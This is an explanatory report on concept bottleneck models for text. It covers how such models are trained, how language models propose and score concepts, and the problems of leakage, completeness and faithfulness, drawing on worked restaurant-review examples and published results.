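# Concept Bottleneck Models for Text: Interpretable Concepts and Summaries as the Basis of Prediction

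## What a concept bottleneck model is and what changes when the input is text

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first describes the input with a short list of properties that a person can name, then computes its answer from that description alone. For example, a model that grades knee x-rays for arthritis might estimate how far the joint space has narrowed and whether there are bone spurs, then use only those estimates to compute the grade. A doctor who doubts the grade can look at the estimates, change one, and see how that affects the grade. Most neural networks don't allow this because they get from pixels or words to an answer through thousands of unnamed internal numbers, which is why people call them black-box models.

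The design comes from image recognition. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to text, first to classify reviews and news articles and later in chatbots. A list of named properties is appealing as an explanation, but it can look like one even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

### Two functions and two losses

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition that later work builds on. The model predicts a label $y$, such as a star rating, from an input $x$. A concept is a property of the input that has a plain name, like "complains about the price", and the concept set is the list of $k$ concepts that the model may use. The model is a composition, $f(g(x))$, in which $g$ turns the input into $k$ numbers, the concept scores, and $f$, the label predictor, turns those scores into the label. The layer of scores is the bottleneck, because $f$ never receives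 $x$ and everything the model uses from the input has to pass through the $k$ scores.

Training minimizes two losses, which are numbers that measure error. The label loss, $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, compares the final prediction with the right answer. The concept loss, $L_C(g(x), c)$, compares the scores with concept labels $c$ that somebody has supplied for the same input. The concept loss ties the third number in the layer to "bone spur". Without it, that number would come to represent whatever helped the prediction, and the model would be an ordinary black box with a narrow middle layer.

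An invented restaurant review shows the arithmetic: "Great pasta, but we waited an hour and the room was freezing." Suppose the concepts are food, service and atmosphere, and that a score is +1 for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 where the review is silent. The review gets +1 for food, −1 for service and −1 for atmosphere. Suppose also that the label predictor is linear, with a base of 3 stars and weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Then the prediction is

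$$3 + 1.2 \times (+1) + 0.8 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times (-1) = 3.0 \text{ stars.}$$

The weights describe the model as a whole because they are the same for every review, with food always counting three times as much as atmosphere. The scores are specific to this review and explain its prediction. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) built a text classifier that works in almost the same way, and they call the weights a global explanation and the scores a local one (*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*).

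Suppose a late friend, rather than the staff, caused the hour's wait. Someone who knows this can set the service score to 0, which raises the prediction to 3.8 stars. Changing a score to correct the prediction, or to see the effect on it, is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention changes a score in the model, not the thing the score describes. The 3.8 is therefore the model's prediction for a review with no opinion on service, and the diner might have given a different rating after a quick meal.

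The example also has no concept for the bill, so if the diner had gone on to complain about it, the model would still have predicted 3.0. Completeness is the degree to which a concept set contains what the label depends on. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states the ideal formally: once the concept values are known, the input should carry almost no further information about the label. The paper adds that real concept sets usually fall short of this.

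### Training the two parts, together or apart

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting $f$ and $g$. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from the input, $f$ learns to predict $y$ from the true concept labels, and the two meet for the first time when the model goes into use. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ actually produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a weighted sum,

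$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \, L_C(g(x), c),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy matters next to label accuracy. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the result approaches a black-box model, and as it grows very large the result approaches sequential training.

In practice, the training methods differ in what the label predictor can adapt to. Suppose $g$ handles sarcasm poorly and often scores "oh, wonderful, cold soup again" as praise for the food. A sequentially trained $f$ is trained on these unreliable food scores and can learn to rely on them less. An independently trained $f$ is trained only on correct food scores, so it relies on the predicted ones too much. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, but says the main advantage of independent training is that the label predictor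 learns from concepts in their human meaning. Joint training also lets the scores themselves shift to suit the label, which helps accuracy but allows leakage, where scores carry information beyond what their names convey.

On images the choice mattered less than one might expect. These are the errors from the 2020 experiments:

| Model | X-ray grading (typical error on a 0–3 scale) | Bird species (share wrong) |
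|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays the bottleneck cost nothing. On birds it cost something, and joint training won most of it back.

The result was different for text. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) ran the same comparison on restaurant and film reviews and found that joint training predicted both labels and concepts more accurately. They think the language model has a lot of capacity left over from its general training, which only joint training lets it use for concepts and labels together. This is a reasonable guess about the cause.

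Scores can also be soft or hard. A soft score keeps a degree of confidence, for example a probability of 0.83 that the review praises the food. A hard score rounds this to a category, such as the +1, 0 and −1 of the restaurant example. Soft scores pass more information to the label predictor. Two reviews at 0.83 and 0.97 both count as praise for the food, but the predictor can learn to use the gap between them, which may reflect something other than food. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) counts hard models as free of leakage by definition, provided that the concept encoder learns without using the label. However, rounding also discards real differences of degree, like the one between lukewarm and rapturous praise.

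Hard scores are also easier to intervene on, because anyone can replace a −1 with a 0. Many soft models pass on logits, which are unbounded numbers not yet converted to probabilities, so no particular value means "true". Koh and colleagues therefore took the logits across the training data and used the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Tan and colleagues did the same for text and added the 50th percentile for "unknown". This works, but the choice of percentile is a convention, and it partly determines how much the prediction changes.

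### From concepts labelled by people to concepts proposed by a language model

Predicting through named attributes predates the term "concept bottleneck model". Koh and colleagues trace it to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals. Neural networks trained directly from input to label soon beat those systems on accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could include the bottleneck and still be competitive on accuracy.

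Their experiments relied on a lot of human labelling. The x-ray data held 36,369 examples that radiologists had assessed on ten concepts, the same ones they use to assign the grade. The bird data held 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. Few tasks have a set of concepts as settled as radiology's, and even fewer also have tens of thousands of examples that experts have already labelled with those concepts.

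Two projects handed the labelling to other models. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called LaBo. They asked GPT-3, a large language model, to describe what each class of object looks like, collected 500 sentences per class, cut them into short phrases and deleted any mention of the class name. A selection step then kept phrases that fit few classes and that together covered many different aspects of a class. To score an image on a phrase they used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers, so that the product of the two lists is large when the picture and phrase match. Only the linear label predictor needed training. With a single labelled picture per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over eleven datasets, against 51.7% for a linear classifier working directly on CLIP's numbers. With all the training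 data, LaBo averaged 85.7% and the linear classifier 87.4%. The language model's descriptions seem to have acted as prior knowledge, which helped most when labelled examples were scarce.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues also took their concepts from GPT-3, asking it for the important features of each class, the things usually found near it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts that rarely occurred in the training images, and concepts too close in meaning to a class name, since predicting a class from its own name would not explain the prediction. They trained a new layer on top of an existing network to match CLIP's scores for the remaining concepts, and a sparse linear layer, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, to predict the class from those concepts. The model reached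 72% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, compared with 76% for the unmodified network.

These methods made bottlenecks easier to build, and they changed what a concept score measures. The x-ray model's score for "bone spur" is based on a radiologist's judgement, while a label-free model relies on CLIP's scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that these may not match what is in a given picture.

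### What is different about text

A concept bottleneck model for images puts what a photograph shows into words, such as "black wings." A review is already in words, but the bottleneck still adds a short, fixed list of concepts on which any two reviews can be compared. The usual alternative for text is to highlight the words that mattered most to the prediction. Tan and colleagues argue that the concept "food" is more informative than a highlighted "lobster" because people discuss restaurants at that level. The length of the list also matters. Ludan and colleagues use at most 30 concepts for a dataset, whereas an earlier system they describe treated every phrase as a concept and ended up with hundreds of thousands.

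Mapping the words of a text to a list of concepts is hard. "We waited an hour" is a complaint about service that doesn't mention service. "The room was freezing" is a complaint about a restaurant but may be praise for an ice hotel. More generally, *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) states that useful concepts in text depend on the task and the context, combine with one another, and are hard to list in advance.

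Negation is hard to represent in a concept score. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, trained a bottleneck whose scores could fall below zero, and found that they could not tell whether a negative score meant that the text left the concept out or that it asserted the opposite. They set all negative scores to zero, which removes the ambiguity but treats silence and denial alike. In a restaurant review, this loses the difference between a diner who never mentions the waiter and one who calls him rude. Tan and colleagues instead gave each concept three values: positive, negative and unknown.

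Concept labels for text are also scarce. An annotator can often label wing colour in an image at a glance, but may have to read a whole review to label one concept. Tan and colleagues labelled film reviews by hand and kept the labelled set to 100.

The main exception is *CEBaB* (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite each review so that only one aspect changed, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown on food, service, ambiance and noise, and five rated it from one to five stars. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. Changing the waiter to friendly raises the rating to five, while changing the lobster to terrible lowers it to two. Real edits were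 longer and messier, but in 99% of them the majority label matched the change the worker had intended.

Because the texts come in such pairs, CEBaB shows how much each aspect affects a rating. Changing food from negative to positive adds 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Deleting a complaint about service adds 0.91 stars, while adding praise to a review that did not mention service adds 0.53. The simple linear model above has one weight per concept and scores of −1, 0 and +1, so it has to give these two changes the same effect. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of reviews, but food and ambiance show the same imbalance. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from how the scores are coded, even when every score is correct.

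Abraham and colleagues made CEBaB to test methods that explain black-box models, and most of those methods could not beat a crude baseline that looked up another review with the right aspect labels. The dataset is now a standard benchmark for text bottlenecks too, though it covers only one kind of document and four concepts. *LIBERTy* (2026) is a newer benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models.

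The last difference is that with text, one language model can do the work for which LaBo needed two: GPT-3 to propose concepts and CLIP to apply them to images. In Ludan and colleagues' system, the language model proposes a concept such as "menu variety", answers a question about that concept for each review, and quotes the passage that supports its answer. It could instead write a sentence or two ("liked the pasta, long wait, cold room") from which a second model predicts the stars, a design called a summary bottleneck in this report. Using one model is convenient, but it means that the same model may choose the concepts, apply them and supply the evidence, with no human judgement involved unless someone checks.

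### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what the prediction depended on. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they think one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and wrongly assumes that the explanation reports what the prediction depended on.

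An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection to how the system reached its answers. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies can disagree.

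The case for a bottleneck rests on the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations, the most common kind, which look for concepts inside a black-box model after it has been trained. Koh and colleagues tried this on their bird classifier by fitting linear probes, simple models that predict a concept from the network's internal numbers. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even better probes would not show that the network uses the concepts they find, because a network can encode "black wings" without using it to predict the label. A network that predicts the concepts and the label side by side from a shared layer has the same problem, since changing one of its concept scores leaves the label unchanged.

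In a bottleneck model the label depends only on the concept scores, unless the designers have added a side channel, a set of unnamed units that carries further information to the output alongside the concepts. This guarantee doesn't cover the step from text to scores, which is usually done by a large neural network as opaque as any other. The restaurant model certainly computed 3.0 from +1, −1 and −1, but the −1 under "service" may have come from the sentence's negative tone rather than the hour's wait. In that case the arithmetic is still correct, but the name "service" is misleading.

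Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise readers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. They point to attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh one word against another, which researchers took to be a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and can vary with the task and the kind of input. We might trust a restaurant model much more on food, which diners tend to discuss outright, than on atmosphere, which they mostly hint at.

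## Where the concepts come from

Three concepts were enough for the restaurant example, but a working model needs a procedure for choosing its concepts, and the choice limits every later step. Most procedures for text now use a language model to suggest concepts. They differ mainly in how much of the data the language model is given beforehand and in how they handle bad suggestions.

### Lists written before training

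The simplest way to get concepts is for people to list them. Tan and colleagues started with the four CEBaB concepts for restaurants and with acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography for films. They then gave each set to ChatGPT and asked what else matters in judging, for example, whether a film is good. In this method, called C3M, the human concepts serve as examples for ChatGPT to follow. Tan and colleagues hoped these examples would let them skip the filtering that Oikarinen and colleagues had needed for image concepts.

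For restaurants, ChatGPT added nine concepts, including price, menu variety and waiting time. Tan and colleagues discarded those that hardly any review mentioned: Wi-Fi (missing from 99.4% of reviews), parking (98.0%) and child-friendliness (93.2%). They kept cleanliness, which was missing from 91.8%, leaving ten concepts in all.

Dropping rare concepts keeps the list short, but a rare concept can still be important. Very few reviews mention food poisoning, for example, but nearly all of those that do will have one star. The remaining concepts also overlap, since an hour's wait for a table could count against waiting time, service or both. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a missing or badly defined concept can skew the whole interpretation.

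C3M starts from four concepts that people wrote. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, write that it frees bottleneck models from predefined concepts, which is therefore only partly true. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, list C3M among the methods that still need predefined concepts.

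Sun and colleagues relied less on people for the concepts in their model, CB-LLM. For each class in a dataset, they wrote four example features, such as "Overpriced" for a negative business review, and asked ChatGPT for more. This takes only one query per class, which a researcher can type into an ordinary chat window. They requested 100 more features per class for film reviews, 50 for news topics and 30 for DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. The finished sets have 208, 216 and 476 concepts, respectively.

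Each of those totals, except the 248 concepts for Yelp business reviews, is the four examples plus the number requested, multiplied by the number of classes. The length of the list therefore depends on the number requested in the prompt and would have been the same for an easier or harder task.

The typical failure is a concept that suits the class but has nothing to do with the text. The Yelp prompt named twelve kinds of business, from medical to media. For an enthusiastic review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the concept that contributed most to the prediction was "Engaging podcasts", and "Thorough examinations" came fourth. For an angry review of a haircut whose price had risen from $25 to $32, "Excessive fees" came second, which fits the review, but "No valet service" was also in the top five. The scoring is partly to blame, but the list made these errors possible because ChatGPT had not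 seen any reviews and listed whatever a happy or unhappy customer of any business might mention.

### Concepts found from errors

Ludan and colleagues used the data to look for concepts. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with an empty concept set and runs this loop 30 times, with GPT-4 as the language model:

1. **Collect errors.** For each training text, the system finds the ten texts with the most similar concept scores and averages the prediction error over that group. The 20 texts with the worst groups go into a prompt. In the first round, when there are no scores yet, the choice is random.
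2. **Propose.** GPT-4 reads these texts with their labels, a description of the task and the list of concepts so far, and writes one new concept.
3. **Refine.** GPT-4 revises the concept with the help of a second prompt, which contains examples of faulty concepts and their corrections.
4. **Retrain.** The system fits the label predictor again with the new concept included.
5. **Keep or discard.** The concept stays only if the score on 100 randomly chosen training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

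If the concept set so far contains only atmosphere and food quality, a three-star review that praises both but calls the menu limited gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything, so no label predictor can separate them. When the prompt includes both reviews, GPT-4 can propose "Menu Variety", a concept that separates them.

A concept in this system is more than a name. GPT-4 writes it as a structured record, and Ludan and colleagues give this one, for product reviews, as a model:

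| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality |
| Description | A product's craftsmanship, durability and overall construction |
| Question | How does the review describe the build quality? |
| Possible answers | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
| Guide to the answers | Positive if the product is sturdy or well made; negative if it is flimsy or breaks easily; uncertain if the comments are vague or mixed; not applicable if the review doesn't mention build quality |
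| Scores | Positive +1, negative −1, the other two 0 |

The record makes a concept much easier to check than a bare phrase like "Engaging podcasts", and anyone can edit it because it is plain text. It also shows choices that a name would not, such as giving a score of 0 both to a review that calls a chair sturdy but cheaply finished and to one that doesn't mention build quality.

In the copy of this record that GPT-4 received, the possible answers were "positive" and "negative", but the scores were for "high" and "low". The system scores any answer it can't match as 0, so a new concept with the same mismatch would score 0 for every text, without an error message.

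The loop's last step has a weakness because it tests each new concept on texts from the training set. When Ludan and colleagues cut the training set to 50 restaurant reviews, performance on new reviews rose until the model had about five concepts and then fell. The later concepts included "Menu Misrepresentation", which none of the five runs with 250 reviews had produced. It presumably fitted one or two of the 50 reviews. With so few texts, the weights are also unstable even when the concepts are good.

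One advantage of the loop is that it can reveal problems in the data. In one of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a sound model has to compare the two. The loop produced the concept "Hypothesis Truthfulness", which concerns only one of them. Earlier research had found that the dataset allows this shortcut. It would have gone unnoticed in a black-box model, but here the concept's name made it visible.

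Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, fixes two of these weaknesses in a version of the loop tested on customer-service dialogues. The language model can merge, remove and redefine concepts as well as add them, and a revision has to reduce the error on separate dialogues by at least 0.01. One round increased the number of concepts from eight to ten and cut that error by about half. There were only 30 separate dialogues, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

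### Concepts that restate the label

Ludan and colleagues checked the quality of their concepts by hand. Three of them judged every concept from six datasets and settled disagreements by majority vote. On average, they found 25% of the concepts redundant, 15% so close to the label that they restated the task, and 9% harder to judge than the task. Another 6% were subjective and only 1% were irrelevant. The judges had built the system, so outsiders might have been stricter. The results also varied widely by dataset. The concepts for sentiment in poems had problems of almost every kind, while those for hate speech were mostly just redundant.

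GPT-4 was evidently good at suggesting relevant concepts but less good at suggesting new ones, even with the existing list in the prompt. Redundant concepts distort the explanation. If the restaurant model had two concepts, "food quality" and "taste of the dishes", the weight of 1.2 for food might split into 0.6 and 0.6. Each would then look less important than service, at 0.8. Someone who corrected only one of the two scores would also see only half of the effect.

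Breaking a judgement into concepts helps only if the concepts are easier to judge than the task itself. Some concepts, unlike wing colour, are harder. For fake news, the loop produced "Fact Checking", but a language model that can't look anything up is no better able to check an article's facts than to say whether the article is fake.

Concepts that restate the label are the most harmful. If the restaurant model gains a concept called "overall quality", the label predictor learns to give it nearly all the weight, because nothing predicts the stars better. The explanation for a five-star prediction is then that the overall quality is high. This is faithful, since the prediction did depend on that score, but it is useless because it doesn't show what about the review led to five stars. That judgement now takes place inside the language model that scores "overall quality", where nobody can see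 it.

Such a concept also makes the weights on other concepts misleading. Once "overall quality" is in the set, the weight on food can shrink towards zero, even if praise for the food produced the high overall score. Someone reading the weights would conclude that food hardly matters. Intervening on "overall quality" is pointless too, because changing its score amounts to changing the answer directly.

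Ludan and colleagues call this problem leakage. It differs from the kind of leakage where a score carries more information than its name conveys, because the score for "overall quality" may match its name exactly, and the problem is the name itself.

The loop keeps any concept that improves the score, even one that merely restates the rating. In five runs on the restaurant reviews, the average squared error ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two best runs were the ones with concepts like "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". Some of their advantage may therefore have come from asking GPT-4 for the rating in other words, rather than from better concepts. This is a reason to be cautious about comparing bottleneck models by accuracy without reading their concepts.

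Lists made class by class have the same problem, though it is less obvious. In Sun and colleagues' model, the top concepts for an encyclopedia entry on the composer Disma Fumagalli included the artist's date of birth, cultural significance and enduring legacy. To apply any of these, one must already have decided that the entry is about an artist, which is the label the model is supposed to predict.

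Some concepts are borderline, such as "Customer Recommendation" in Yelp reviews. The Text Bottleneck Model's error dropped sharply when the loop found this concept. Whether a customer recommends a place is close to how many stars they give it, but a recommendation is often an explicit statement that a reader can find and quote, which is rarely true of "overall quality". A reasonable test is whether two people who disagreed about the rating could still agree on the concept, for example because both could find the sentence "I'd send my friends here".

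### Search with the language model as a prior

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) objects to both approaches above. A list written in advance can't be long enough, because every concept has endless variants. For predicting whether a patient will return to hospital, "smoking status" might be less useful than "has quit smoking" or the broader "substance use", and nobody knows which is most useful until they look at the data. Proposing concepts from errors does use the data, but the language model is given only a few texts at a time, so its proposals may be poor.

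Their method, BC-LLM, treats the choice as a problem of Bayesian inference. It looks for sets of $K$ concepts, usually about five, that are probable given the training texts $X$ and their labels $y$:

$$p(\text{set} \mid y, X) \propto p(y \mid \text{set}, X) \times p(\text{set}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the set accounts for the labels. The second, the prior, measures how plausible the set was before anyone looked at the data. Nobody can write down a prior over every question one might ask about a text, so the language model's suggestions take its place.

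The search begins with key phrases that the language model extracts from each text, such as "diabetes" from a doctor's note. The most predictive phrases become the first $K$ concepts, in the form of questions like "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" The system then takes each concept in turn, drops it, gets candidate replacements from the language model, and decides whether to swap one in.

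It is hard to decide how much data to give the language model when it proposes a replacement concept. With no data, most of its proposals will be irrelevant, and the search will waste time rejecting them. But if the model is given all the data, none is left to check its proposals independently. The probability of accepting a proposal then becomes 1, so every bad proposal is accepted.

Feng and colleagues split the data at random, for example in half. The language model makes its proposal from one part, $S$, and the system tests it on the rest, $R$. It accepts the candidate with probability

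$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_R \mid y_S, \text{set with the candidate}, X)}{p(y_R \mid y_S, \text{current set}, X)}\right\}.$$

If the labels in $R$ are more probable with the candidate than with the old concept, the candidate always replaces it. If they are half as probable, the candidate replaces it half of the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck on the first decent set of concepts. The method then makes a new random split of the data for the next concept. In practice, the language model proposes several candidates at once, and the method uses a slightly longer formula to choose among them.

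This improves on the last step of the Text Bottleneck loop, because the texts that inspired a concept are no longer used to judge it. With five concepts and about five passes, the system also has to score far fewer concepts than the hundreds that a long list requires.

The output is a collection of concept sets, and the model averages their predictions. The share of sets that include a concept indicates how certain its selection is. For example, "substance use" might appear in nearly all of the sets and "lives alone" in a few. The drawback is that the user has to read several small models instead of one. In a hospital test, clinicians still found the results much easier to interpret and act on than those of the comparison methods.

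Feng and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, the search finds the set of $K$ concepts that best predicts the label, even if the language model's prior is bad. The theorem assumes that the search runs until it converges, which five passes may not achieve. The method protects against irrelevant concepts and concepts that predict the label only by chance, but not against concepts that restate the label. For a restaurant review, "overall quality" would predict the label very well, and the formula for $\alpha$ would favor it.

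### Adding concepts until the set is complete

A fixed $K$ leaves open whether five concepts are enough. Bhan and colleagues try to determine the number from the data. Their method, CT-CBM, converts an already trained classifier into a bottleneck model. A small language model first identifies the topics of each text, and a clustering step then groups similar topics, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities". This takes one query per text, regardless of how many concepts it produces.

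The system then ranks the candidates by multiplying two numbers. The first is importance. Let $v_c$ be the average of the classifier's internal numbers over texts with concept $c$, minus the average over texts without it. This gives a direction that stands for the concept inside the classifier. Let $a(x)$ be a list of how much each internal number contributed to the prediction for text $x$, which the system estimates with a standard technique called integrated gradients. The importance of the concept is then

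$$I(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| v_c \cdot a(x_i) \right|,$$

which is large when the numbers that drive predictions line up with the concept's direction.

The second number measures how easily the concept can be detected. The system predicts that a text has the concept if the text's internal numbers lie further along $v_c$ than those of the median text. It then scores these predictions against the concept labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

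This rule puts rare concepts at a disadvantage. It marks half of all texts as positive, so for a concept that appears in 5% of texts, at least nine out of ten positives are wrong. Even with perfect detection, that concept can't score above 0.18, while a concept in half of the texts can reach 1. As in C3M, food poisoning would probably not make the list, although here the importance score could partly offset its low detection score.

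CT-CBM begins with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts and adds more in rounds. In each round it trains two versions of the model. One predicts from the concepts alone, and the other also has a side channel that can pass along anything the concepts miss. The process stops when

$$\text{accuracy with concepts alone} \ \ge\ (1 - 0.05) \times \text{accuracy with the side channel},$$

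and the system then removes the side channel. The idea is that if the side channel adds almost nothing, the concepts already contain what the prediction needs.

This is the most practical test of completeness among these methods, but it is looser than Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, under which the input should add almost nothing once the concepts are known. If the model reaches 92% with the side channel, it can count as complete at 87.4% without it. The test also compares the model only with its own side-channel version, and the original classifier may do better than both. On medical abstracts, one CT-CBM model ended with 15 concepts and 56.7% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the classifier it came from, so that concept set seems incomplete.

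Neither the test nor the formal definition rules out a concept that restates the label. "Overall quality" could make a set complete on its own, because the rest of the review would add little information about the star rating. Completeness is a useful measure only after someone removes such concepts.

Clustering can also produce strange names. In one CT-CBM model for news, changing the word "stock" to "man" in an article switched the prediction from business to sport. In the model's explanation, the main concept changed from financial terms to "Acronyms/initials". Bhan and colleagues rightly present this as a case where the bottleneck reveals a misunderstanding. It also shows that a concept can pass the tests for importance and detectability and still make little sense as a reason for a prediction.

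### Naming concepts after training

All of these methods name a concept before the final model uses it, whereas Ranjbar and colleagues name it afterward. Their gated concept adapters are small modules attached to several layers of a language model, and each produces a set of numbers from which the model makes its prediction. Training rewards accurate predictions and, to varying degrees, numbers that are active for few texts and don't duplicate one another, without anyone specifying what the numbers should mean.

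Each number gets a name only once training is finished. The researchers collect the phrases and example texts that raise the number most, along with phrases that lower it. Two language models suggest names from this evidence, and a third decides between them. Training can create whatever concepts the task requires, which avoids the problem of a concept missing from the original list. However, a number's name may not describe it accurately, because a number that helps with the prediction need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

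Ranjbar and colleagues had language models audit 300 of the names, 100 for each of three tasks, without showing the models the task labels. The evidence supported 65% of the names under strict criteria and 71.3% under looser ones. Some of the remaining names were too narrow. The evidence for "Oil" included oil prices but also welfare protests and the collapse of an airport building. Other names were wrong, such as "Politics" for a concept whose main evidence was "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United".

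Roughly a third of the names fail a strict check, and the check relied on language models, which agreed with one another less on toxic comments than on emotions or news. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as descriptions that help with inspection and don't claim that they are what the numbers mean. This caution is right, but it means people can't rely on the names when correcting the model, and such corrections were part of the purpose of a concept bottleneck. A doctor can correct the value for "bone spur" because the meaning of that concept was fixed in advance, whereas correcting the value for "Politics" would be a mistake if the number actually tracks football injuries.

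### Short sets and long ones

BC-LLM produces about five concepts, CT-CBM 12 to 19, the Text Bottleneck Model up to 30, and CB-LLM as many as 476. A person can read all of a short set. With 476 concepts and 14 classes, the label predictor has 6,664 weights, and although training sets many of them to zero, hardly anyone will study the rest. Users of a long set see the top five concepts for each prediction, which explains single cases but not how the model works overall. They are also unlikely to notice duplicates or a concept that restates the label.

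A longer set of concepts may leave less out, but length doesn't guarantee completeness. A hundred guesses about why people dislike films may repeat the same reasons many times and still miss what a particular reviewer disliked. When Bhan and colleagues compared CT-CBM with C3M and CB-LLM on five datasets, CT-CBM was about as accurate with fewer concepts than the 41 to 78 used by the other two. Most of the additional concepts were apparently unnecessary, at least for sorting texts into broad categories.

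This favours short sets, but rare concepts barely affect overall accuracy. If one review in 200 mentions food poisoning and the model gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, well within a 5% tolerance. Yet its explanations of those reviews leave out the only thing that mattered to the diners. A short set therefore works best when someone reads the texts the model gets wrong and adds an occasional concept by hand, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

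## How a text is scored on each concept

Once the concepts are chosen, every text needs a score for each one. Radiologists supplied these scores for the knee x-rays. For text, the scores usually come from a large language model that answers a question about each concept, an embedding model that measures how close the text is to the concept's name, or a small model trained to imitate a large one. The three methods differ greatly in cost and make different mistakes.

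### Asking a language model

In the Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 receives a review along with the description, question and answer guide from the concept's record, but no labelled examples of the concept. For menu variety, the question asks how the review describes the variety and originality of the menu. GPT-4 chooses between "wide variety", which the system converts to +1, "low variety", which becomes −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable", which both become 0. GPT-4 must also quote a supporting passage. For one review, it answered "wide variety" and quoted "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed".

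The quotation makes the score easy to check, because a reader can judge whether feeding four generations shows that a menu is varied. But it doesn't prove how GPT-4 reached its answer. GPT-4 writes both the answer and the quotation, so it could have based the answer on the review's general tone and then found a passage to fit.

Ludan and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers by giving crowd workers the same questions. On restaurant reviews, the median correlation between GPT-4's scores and the workers' was 0.814, and the median rate of identical answers was 89.3%. The means were lower, at 0.759 and 82.4%, because agreement was much worse on a few concepts than on the rest. On fake news, the medians were much lower, at 0.317 and 54.9%.

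Ludan and colleagues attribute most of this drop to concepts like "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 labeled articles as fact-checkable without having anything to check them against. A restaurant review contains the diner's opinion of the food, so a careful reader can usually identify it. But whether a claim can be verified depends on records outside the article, and an invented article can include names, dates and figures just as a true one can. A language model with web search could look for those records, but the score would then depend on more than the text, and a quotation from the article could no longer support it.

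A high rate of agreement with human labels can also make a scorer look better than it is. Tan and colleagues had ChatGPT label reviews as positive, negative or unknown on each concept, after showing it one human-labelled example of each answer. The table compares its accuracy with the share of reviews that have the most common human label, which is the accuracy of always giving that label.

| Concept | ChatGPT's accuracy | Most common human label |
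|---|---|---|
| Food | 77.9% | 40.8% (positive) |
| Service | 78.7% | 48.2% (unknown) |
| Ambiance | 69.2% | 65.2% (unknown) |
| Noise | 77.7% | 78.7% (unknown) |
| Acting | 73.0% | 38.0% (negative) |
| Storyline | 64.0% | 40.0% (negative) |
| Emotional arousal | 60.5% | 37.0% (negative) |
| Cinematography | 66.5% | 59.0% (negative) |

ChatGPT did well on food and service, but its accuracy on noise was a percentage point lower than if it had labeled every review "unknown". Its noise labels may still be useful, since it presumably caught some real complaints, but accuracy doesn't measure this. Correlation is a better measure for concepts that few texts mention, because a scorer can't do well by giving every text the same answer.

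All these figures date from 2023, and newer language models probably answer more accurately.

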